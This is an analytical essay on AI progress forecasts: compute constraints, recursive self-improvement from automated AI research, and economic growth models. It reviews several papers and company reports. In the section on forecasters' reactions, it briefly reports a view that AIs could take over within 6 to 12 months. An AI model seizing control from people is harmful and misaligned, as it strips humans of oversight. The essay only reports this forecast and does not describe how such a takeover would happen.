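Scarce compute would also hold back capabilities directly, because developers would have less of it for training models. Whitfill and colleagues combine this effect with the effect on research to forecast METR's time horizon. They start from two trends between 2019 and 2025. The 50 percent time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's total compute for training and experiments also grew at a constant rate.

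They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute (training compute × A). If e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by one percent, then

growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + growth of A)

Algorithmic efficiency, A, follows the idea production function with experimental compute as the only research input, so in a steady state it grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, the equation becomes

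growth of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × g

The time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, and λ/β is a constant, so e must have been constant too. If e stays constant, time horizon growth will remain proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate. The horizon has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year, so compute that grows 3.3-fold a year lengthens the horizon 3.3-fold. If compute growth fell to 1.8-fold a year, half the old rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon would double every 14 months. If it fell to the 1.4-fold a year that Nesov expects once budgets level off, the horizon would double about every two years.

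Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether e is constant. Each developer trained several sizes of model with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family come mostly from compute. They measured Llama's time horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated other horizons from benchmark scores. If e is constant, the results should fall on straight lines with the same slope when both axes are logarithmic.

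A single slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The lines flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained Llama models of every size on the same text. When the researchers replaced actual compute with the smaller amount that a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same prediction error, the single slope explained 94.9 percent.

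The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of training compute but only two model families. Because algorithms barely differ within a family, it tests only the link from compute to the time horizon, not the more doubtful assumption that experimental compute alone determines algorithmic progress.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in the press in September 2025, and assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. In their forecast, compute growth stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. Models reach a 50 percent time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, they reach a one-month horizon seven years later than the trend suggests.

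A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after it begins. Suppose progress fell to a third of its old pace at the start of 2028. A milestone due one year later on the old trend would take three years, so it would arrive two years late. A milestone due three years later would arrive six years late. Models need two or three more doublings in task length to do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability than with 50 percent, so the slowdown would delay the 80 percent milestone more.

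The delays would be even longer if the flattening in the test is real. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for it, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

### What the forecast assumes

The forecast rules out self-sustaining acceleration by assumption. It treats experimental compute as the only research input, so a million excellent AI researchers would add nothing to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and present the forecast as conditional on that assumption. It can show what happens if compute limits research, but citing it as evidence that compute will stop an acceleration would be circular.

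In an appendix they add human researchers, using a product form in which the elasticity of substitution is one. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth then lowers time horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. They seem to have swapped the weights, giving researchers the 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill had estimated for compute. The swap hardly matters, because if compute grows 3.7-fold a year, the fall is about 43 percent with their weights and 47 percent with the weights reversed.

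The difference between 45 and 50 percent is small because human staff grows slowly. AI agents could make research labour grow much faster. With compute's weight at 0.67, the fall would shrink to about 22 percent if effective research labour grew tenfold a year, and it would disappear if that labour grew almost 50-fold a year. If the elasticity is below one, even growth that fast would offset the fall only until research effort neared its ceiling.

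OpenAI has also changed its spending plans since 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of spending about $1.4 trillion on computing power and data centres. *OpenAI Tempers Compute Spending Target To $600 Billion* (Mathew, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion through 2030. New agreements with cloud providers later raised the projection to around $750 billion, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* (2026). The company has also raised its forecasts of how much cash it will burn. In the third quarter of 2025 it forecast $47 billion for 2028, and in the first quarter of 2026 it forecast $85 billion for the same year, according to The Decoder.

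The increase from $600 billion to $750 billion would postpone a slowdown less than one might expect from its size. If the totals cover 2026 to 2030 and spending grows at a steady rate from the $50 billion planned for 2026, it would have to grow about 45 percent a year to total $600 billion and about 57 percent to total $750 billion. If a dollar also buys 1.4 times as much calculation each year as the year before, compute would grow about 2-fold a year under the old projection and 2.2-fold under the new one, both far below 3.3-fold. At those rates, the time horizon would double every 10 to 12 months in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. Spending may instead rise faster at first and more slowly later, which would make the near-term slowdown milder.

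A more serious problem is that time horizon growth has not stayed constant. METR's later fits show the horizon doubling roughly every three to four months since 2024. That is at least eightfold growth a year, while OpenAI's compute has grown only about three- to fourfold a year. Either each increase in compute now lengthens the horizon by more than it used to, or something other than total compute has contributed. If each increase now has a larger effect, halving compute growth would still halve the horizon's growth rate, but from a faster starting rate, so a four-month doubling time would become eight months. If the change came from training models to reason, part of the growth might continue without more compute, or it might fade once reinforcement learning can no longer take a growing share of total compute.

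The choice of trend strongly affects the dates. If METR's recent trends hold, models will complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's 2025 projections begins. Scarce compute would then delay models' ability to do tasks of several months or years, but would hardly affect the one-month milestone, which Whitfill and colleagues put in 2033.

The forecast also assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately to slower compute growth, so it shows that progress slowing too soon. The assumption is roughly right while compute is growing quickly, but the adjustment takes longer when compute grows more slowly. If λ is 0.75, half of the adjustment takes about nine months when experimental compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and more than two years when it grows 1.5-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency would keep improving faster than its new steady rate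 during that time, so the first few years of a compute slowdown would reduce progress less than the forecast shows.

In one run of the AI Futures Project's model, which does include AI labour, forecasters stopped all growth in training and experimental compute at the start of 2027, and the date when AI can do all coding moved from 2030 to 2039. When they stopped growth at the start of 2029 instead, the date moved only to March 2031, about a year later than with no stop. Developers keep the chips they already have, and in this model two more years of growth give them most of the compute they need to automate coding. These dates depend on one forecaster's parameters, but they suggest that the timing of a stop may matter as much as whether one happens.

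## Whether AI that does AI research can sustain its own acceleration

If compute and human staff grow more slowly, AI systems that do research could make up some or all of the difference. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smart enough to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Economists who have since modelled the process are less certain. Better AI adds research effort, but each improvement takes more effort to find than the last, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up with no growth in human researchers or compute, which might not happen even if AI took over all AI research.

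### Whether each doubling takes longer than the last

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the best-known case for such an acceleration in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI can do every task in AI research and that the stock of chips then stops growing. In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the following doublings take:

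| | Papers for each doubling | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Progress fizzles out | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, the growing workforce more than makes up for it. In the second row, the times never add up to more than eight months, however many doublings there are. Growth therefore becomes infinite in the example, though in reality physical limits would stop it first.

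The dividing line is a return to research of one. If the return is r, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, while the workforce doubles, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Suppose that the first doubling takes a month:

| Return to research | Days for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 |
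| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 |

Even with a return of 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as AI improves today from better software and growing compute combined. Full automation could therefore postpone a slowdown by about a year, even though the acceleration would not sustain itself.

Their estimate of the return starts from Erdil and colleagues' figures for computer vision and other software. They add a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general, because typical efficiency grew 28 percent a year while the number of programmers grew about 7 percent. They then raise the estimate by perhaps up to a factor of two for improvements made after pretraining, and by perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency measures miss, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. They lower this range to 0.5 to 2 for a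 world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more compute every year.

These adjustments are guesses, and the threshold is in the middle of the final range. The starting figures are also probably too high, since they count authors and leave out experimental compute. The estimate shows only that self-sustaining acceleration is possible.

The size of the AI workforce is less doubtful. The chips that train a leading model can later run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years they could run many millions. The first fully capable systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But the computing time needed would fall as software improved.

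Millions of copies may not work well together. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the usual inference of an explosion from historical growth rates, because those rates come from research communities that grew over years. If a company added a million researchers in a month, many would have to wait for each other's results or try the same things.

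Training also takes time, but Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten it. A 30-fold gain could cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the duration of each feedback cycle rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without that.

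*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar limit with a separate model. If each gain in research ability produces a gain 1.5 times as large in the next generation, and a generation takes six months, gains can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. More compute or staff can't raise that limit, but a shorter development cycle can.

### Software, chips and money together

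*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to a network of research fields. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers improve software. The economy adds another loop, because AI raises output and some of that output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

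Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can sustain one together. Suppose that 1 percent better software raises the rate of software improvement by 0.6 percent and the rate of chip improvement by 0.5 percent, and that 1 percent better chips raise the rate of chip improvement by 0.6 percent and the rate of software improvement by 0.5 percent. If either technology stopped improving, progress in the other would slow down. If both improve by 1 percent, each one's rate of improvement rises by 1.1 percent, so both accelerate. Burtsev shows that AI companies that learn from each other can also accelerate together, even if none of them could sustain an acceleration alone.

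In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this as long as AI kept taking over the remaining tasks fast enough. The simulation covers what might follow full automation of software research, which no company has reached, but not when that automation might happen. New factories and power plants take years to build, so the feedback loops through chips and money would be slower than the software loop and would help little in a compute shortage that began next year.

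### One index point, 15 percent more research

Eth and Davidson assume that AI does all the research, so that twice the efficiency means twice the researchers. AI does only part of it today. Cunningham and colleagues therefore measure the strength of the loop as a product of three numbers, and an acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

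Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add research effort, and the extra effort improves algorithms again. Each of these three effects can be measured as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. If the product of the three elasticities is above one, each round of improvement is larger than the one before.

They set the return to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency, human staff and experimental compute had all been growing about threefold a year. They set the response of capability at 6.5, the number of points that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gains when compute grows 2.7-fold, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. For the product of all three values to exceed one, the unknown third value, the response of research effort, must be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.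 This means one more ECI point must add about 15 percent to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this test, the acceleration would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much an ECI point has added to productivity in practice, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent. At that time studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported getting about four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold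 gain over those 16 points.

The comparison is loose because the survey asked about a different model from the one at the end of the 16 points. The fourfold figure is also the staff's own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

### Changing one number at a time

Reasonable changes to the inputs can reverse the result. The top row of the table is the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. The other rows are not in their paper. Each applies the paper's formula with one assumption changed.

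| Assumption | Needed per ECI point | Observed per ECI point | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in the paper | 15% | 9% | no |
| Algorithms improve 10x a year, not 3x | 7% | 9% | yes |
| The same, with the value of 6.5 adjusted to match | 12% | 9% | no |
| AI doubles research effort instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% | no |
| Research effort has grown 5x a year, not 3x | 23% | 9% | no |
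| Staff time is only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | no |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% | yes |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the high estimate from Epoch AI, while research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent. But the rest of the calculation has to use the same rate. Effective compute would then have grown 40-fold a year for the same gain in ECI points, as calculated earlier, so each 2.7-fold increase adds about 4 points instead of 6.5. That raises the threshold to 12 percent, and the loop is again too weak. Faster algorithmic progress therefore helps the case for acceleration much less than it first seems to.

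The effect of AI on research effort is a larger uncertainty. The survey covered people's work, but research also needs experimental compute, which AI can't produce by writing code. If staff time has an exponent of one third in research effort, a fourfold gain in staff output raises research effort only about 1.6-fold.

The last row is the best reason to doubt the reassuring result. The 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If AI helped little over the first eight points and all the benefit came in the last eight, the loop has already passed the threshold, and nobody has published figures that could rule this out.

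Spending gives a second way to estimate the response. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of a model. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, each point raises total research effort by that percentage times the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. With a share of 10 percent, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 percent. The share would have to be at least half to reach the 15 percent threshold. The estimates are old, and no company publishes the share. But full automation matters so much because, if nearly all research spending went on AI researchers, each point would add close to 15 to 30 percent, and a return to research of one would be about enough.

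### What a weaker loop can still do

The paper's values put the strength of the loop at about 0.56 (0.087 × 6.5). A loop of that strength would not sustain an acceleration, but it would soften a slowdown. Suppose, as in the earlier example with a β of one, that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year and that all other inputs then stop growing:

| Strength of the loop | Gain in algorithmic efficiency after 1 year | After 5 years |
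|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1x | 6.5x |
| 0.56 | 2.5x | 16x |
| 0.75 | 2.6x | 32x |
| 1 | 3x | 243x |
| 1.2 | 3.5x | infinite after 4.6 years |

The rows differ little after one year, so a year of data from a company with fixed inputs might not show which case applies. After five years, a loop of 0.56 has produced two and a half times as much progress as no loop, but only a small part of the 243-fold gain that the old trend would have brought.

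If staff and experimental compute keep growing, but more slowly, a loop of strength m multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress they can sustain in the long run by 1 ÷ (1 − m). A loop of strength 0.5 would double that rate, which would offset a halving of the growth in staff and experimental compute. It would not offset slower growth in the compute used to train models. If AI's help is already part of the recent pace of progress, a forecaster can't count it again as an offset, and only a further strengthening of the loop would compensate for the slowdown.

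### Narrow gains and short spurts

To accelerate its own progress, AI only needs to be good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably also speed up progress on other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and much of programming, more than on messier work.

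Broad capabilities speed up only if better algorithms keep improving them. For example, suppose that each tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency makes algorithms improve 26 percent faster but halves the effect of algorithmic progress on broad capabilities. Broad capabilities would then improve 37 percent more slowly after each tenfold gain, even during an algorithmic explosion. Progress could therefore accelerate on a coding benchmark while slowing in office work. Narrow progress could also spill over into broad capabilities, for instance if AI discovered a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples.

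An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and making it 100 times as efficient raises it 1.98-fold. The overall gain stays below twofold unless AI also improves the other process. Some processes also have little room to improve. If the software that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double. AI is likely to help most where testing a new idea takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and least in developing new architectures.

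Burtsev's model also produces temporary accelerations, because research gets harder as a field approaches the limit of its current methods. With his standard settings and a constant feedback of twice the strength initially needed to accelerate progress, the acceleration ends halfway to the limit. A major new method could move the limit and start another acceleration.

There is some evidence that AI agents use up the easy improvements quickly. METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found speedups cheaply at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The returns to human work, which costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup, fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one well-studied program, so they may be only weak evidence about a company's own research.

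### The companies' own figures

Most published data on automated research show how much AI companies use AI, which is easier to measure than how much research it adds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Even if eight times the code meant eight times the research, the gain spread over the same 16 ECI points would be 13 percent a point, just under the threshold. The research gain is almost certainly smaller, since writing code is only one part of research and AI may write longer programs than people do.

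The same report compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at decision points in real projects. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. This result is more relevant than the volume of code, because deciding what to try is the part of research that many people expect AI to learn last.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If Claude did that 26 percent with no human time and people did the rest at their old speed, the same staff could get 1.35 times as much done. A fourfold gain would require Claude to do three quarters of the work without human time, or to make people much faster at the rest.

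OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities. But in OpenAI's own task data, its agents succeeded at only 35 percent of four- to eight-hour tasks in October.

OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. People who expect AI progress to accelerate quickly cite this as a sign of how valuable AI has become for research. It also means that research effort is growing faster than before. Unless algorithms are improving faster as well, the return to research is falling.

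The pace of progress is better evidence of acceleration than how much researchers use AI. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup is too uncertain to settle whether the pace has doubled. METR guesses that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration is due to AI, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*.

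This allows a rough check on the staff survey. If 80 percent of the increase is due to AI, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Growth in training compute didn't cause the increase, so the increase came from algorithms. If algorithms accounted for 44 percent of earlier progress, AI has made them improve about 2.6 times as fast. Assuming that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort, this is a gain of 6 percent for each of the 16 ECI points, or less if the range is extended to the newer models that METR studied. The result lies between the 9 percent from the survey and the 4 percent from a twofold gain, and is well below the threshold. But it depends heavily on METR's guess and on data that outsiders can't see.

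Doubling the pace of AI progress wouldn't prove that the acceleration sustains itself. Burtsev points out that fast progress can come from more compute or staff while the feedback loop from AI doing AI research is weak, and that this loop can pass the threshold for sustaining itself before any acceleration is visible. Companies keep adding chips and people, so nobody has observed what AI systems that do research achieve when the other inputs stay constant.

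### Naam's essay and the replies

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, but with their values the loop needs to be only about 1.8 times stronger. Two of the changes in the table above are enough to produce a gap like Naam's. If staff time is a third of research effort, the loop has to be about 5 times stronger. If AI has also only doubled what staff get done, it has to be about 11 times stronger.

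According to Noahpinion's summary, Naam also argues that AI can do only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability adds less speed than the last, that faster progress would take exponentially more compute and money, and that progress had not yet accelerated. He suggests that better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace, which fits the idea production function. If he is right, AI that does AI research could prevent a slowdown without ever causing an explosion.

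According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but estimate that each unit of progress now requires more research spending, which suggests that ideas in AI are getting harder to find.

METR's report on Anthropic, published five weeks after Naam's essay, weakens his claim that there was no acceleration, at least for that one company. It weakens his claim about the strength of the loop less, since the rough check above still puts the loop well below the threshold. Naam writes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

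Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which models went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving famous open problems in 2026. He argues that both reward persistence and the ability to find many easy gains. If he is right, AI's usefulness in research could jump in the same way, and the average of the past two years is a poor guide to where AI is heading. The comparison is good for tasks with quick, cheap tests but weaker for questions that need a large training run, because checking a proof costs little, while testing a new architecture may cost millions of dollars.

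Other forecasters moved their dates after METR's report. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Paul Christiano now expect faster progress. It says Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Zvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also questions whether people should be so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's graph, which is a fair criticism of anyone who changed their forecast by years because of it. The graph shows that one company sped up, but a forecast of runaway progress also needs an estimate of how much research effort the next ECI point will add, and METR's public findings don't include one.

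## What forecasts of economic growth say about AI progress

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on GDP assume some level of AI capability and estimate how much output it would add. They don't forecast AI progress itself, so a low estimate is compatible with almost any view of how fast models will improve.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts three paths of AI capability into the same economic model. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and growth reaches 15 percent a year. These results can't show which path AI will take, because the economists chose the paths in advance.

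### The same formula with different inputs

Two papers from 2024 show how much depends on the inputs. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth*, both estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity over ten years with this formula:

productivity gain = share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks that are profitable to automate × average cost saving × labour's share of value added

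The last term is there because the savings apply only to labour costs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
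| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The forecasts differ tenfold because they multiply three figures together, and each figure differs moderately between them. If Acemoglu had used Aghion and Bunel's figure for exposed tasks and kept his own figures for the rest, he would have forecast a gain of 2 percent.

Only some of the inputs to Acemoglu's forecast concern what AI can do. The share of tasks that are profitable to automate also depends on prices and on how easily firms can reorganise their work. Multiplying his first two inputs gives 4.6 percent of the economy's work. The forecast would be the same if AI could do every task but firms found it profitable to automate only that share.

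AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* objects that a widely cited low estimate, apparently Acemoglu's, essentially freezes AI at its 2023 capabilities for ten years. According to Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, the economist Tyler Cowen complains that Acemoglu's paper assumes AI won't do new things. Both objections are good reasons to distrust the paper's 0.66 percent estimate as a forecast for the 2030s. They are also reasons not to cite it as evidence of slow AI progress, because fixed capabilities would be an assumption of the paper, not a finding.

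### Why unlimited software adds 2 percent

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, but gives a reason why even very capable AI might add little to output for a long time. Someone with a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to choose the hypothesis and decide what to calculate. Jones calls these remaining tasks weak links because they limit the output of the whole process.

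The journal version of the article, which 冷眸 (2026) translated as *AI与我们的经济未来*, includes a simple model with two tasks, only one of which machines can do. The elasticity of substitution between them is one half. If the first task accounts for a share s of spending, an unlimited supply of it multiplies total output by

1 ÷ (1 − s)

Jones applies this to software, which is about 2 percent of US GDP. Unlimited software would multiply output by 1 ÷ 0.98, a gain of 2 percent. Ten times as much software would already raise output by 1.8 percent, and going from ten times to a million times would add only another 0.2 percent. AI could therefore become vastly better at programming with almost no further effect on GDP, unless better software also sped up other work.

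For other elasticities, written σ, output rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−σ ÷ (1 − σ)):

| Share of spending on the automated task | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005x | 1.02x | 1.08x |
| 20% | 1.06x | 1.25x | 2.4x |
| 50% | 1.19x | 2x | 16x |
| 90% | 1.8x | 10x | 10,000x |

Jones also calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). That figure matches an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. With the elasticity of 0.5 from his two-task example, the same AI would double output.

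*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds weak links into a full model of growth. In a preliminary draft from January, Jones and Tonetti calibrated the model to the history of automation in the United States and found that automation would make output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would otherwise be. In May, Jones also presented simulations in which every task improves at the pace of Moore's law. In those simulations, growth reaches 13 percent a year within about three decades, even with weak links. The low forecast therefore depends partly on assuming that AI will automate work at the historical pace.

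Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the related objection that a sufficiently general AI might take over the remaining human tasks much faster than machines have in the past. Historically, machines have taken over about 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and at that rate half of today's human tasks would still need people in 34 years. Once no weak links were left, the elasticity would stop mattering. This is a good objection to the dates, but the last few tasks can limit output for a long time. At an elasticity of 0.2, automating tasks that account for 90 percent of spending doesn't quite double output.

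Other models give much higher growth with less automation. In Epoch AI's *ai and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Jones also co-wrote the scenarios in which growth reaches 15 percent with AI doing almost half of cognitive work. (He has been a paid employee of Anthropic since the end of June 2026 but finished the article on weak links before then.) His figure of 19 percent is a one-time gain with everything else held fixed, while the scenarios also include innovation, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, economists can evidently assume similar AI capabilities and reach very different growth forecasts.

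### Rapid AI progress with 4 to 5 percent growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. Yet they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline but don't call it a forecast, and they say the uncertainty is enormous. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

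They recommend considering how wealthy people will become before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7 percent a year, while one that becomes ten times as large in that time grows 16.6 percent a year. The recent US rate is about 2 percent, so even 4 to 5 percent would be a very large change.

According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth would require all of the following:

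- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI can produce, instead of shifting to goods and services that still need people or scarce materials.
- Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

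The first four could fail while models kept improving. For example, a model might be able to do an accountant's entire job years before most firms let it. Only the fifth directly concerns how fast technology improves, so citing Moll and Imas as evidence for an AI slowdown is a misreading.

In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people separately what they expected AI to be able to do by 2030 and how much they expected the economy to grow under different speeds of AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 401 ordinary Americans, 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, and 38 forecasters with strong track records.

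The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual GDP growth of only 2.5 percent, half a percentage point above the typical medium-run forecast from government agencies and private forecasters. In the rapid-progress scenario, where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the economists expected growth of 3.5 percent by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Even in the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

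Disagreement about AI capabilities accounted for only 5.2 percent of the variance in the forecasts. Most of the rest came from disagreement about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. A person's growth forecast therefore reveals very little about how fast that person expects AI to improve. The survey is less useful for judging whether 3.5 percent is right, since nobody has seen an economy with the kind of AI described in the rapid scenario.

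### Two ways growth affects AI progress

If AI adds little to economic output, investors may stop increasing their spending on compute before they reach the funding ceiling discussed earlier. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) reports that productivity may have to nearly triple to justify about $1 trillion of investment. A company can still earn more from AI without much GDP growth if it takes business from other firms or its customers spend less on wages.

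Once compute spending reaches a fixed share of GDP, it can grow only as fast as GDP. If calculation per dollar also keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, compute would grow as follows:

| GDP growth per year | Compute growth per year | Compute growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.44x | 37x |
| 4.5% | 1.46x | 45x |
| 15% | 1.61x | 117x |

The difference between the survey's 2.5 percent and Moll and Imas's 4 to 5 percent therefore hardly affects compute. Economic growth of 15 percent would affect it more, but compute would still grow much more slowly than it does now. In formal models where output feeds back into compute, this loop has little effect within a decade unless growth is very fast.

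Weak links may also slow AI research. Jones and Tonetti apply the argument to the production of ideas as well as goods. Suppose writing code accounts for 40 percent of the cost of AI research, and AI makes it unlimited and free. Research output would rise 1.14-fold if the elasticity of substitution between research tasks were 0.2, and 1.67-fold if it were 0.5. Forethought thinks the elasticity between researchers and compute might be at least 0.83. If research tasks could replace each other that easily, output would rise at least about twelvefold.

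Nobody has measured this elasticity for the tasks within AI research, and the value for the whole economy may be a poor substitute. Most AI research happens on computers, so one general system could take over many of its tasks at about the same time, whereas the economy also includes physical work such as building houses and caring for patients. But compute for experiments would remain a bottleneck even if AI did all the work of human researchers. Bottlenecks could therefore slow AI progress, but a forecast of GDP growth provides no evidence of how strong they are in AI research.

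### Weak productivity statistics in 2026

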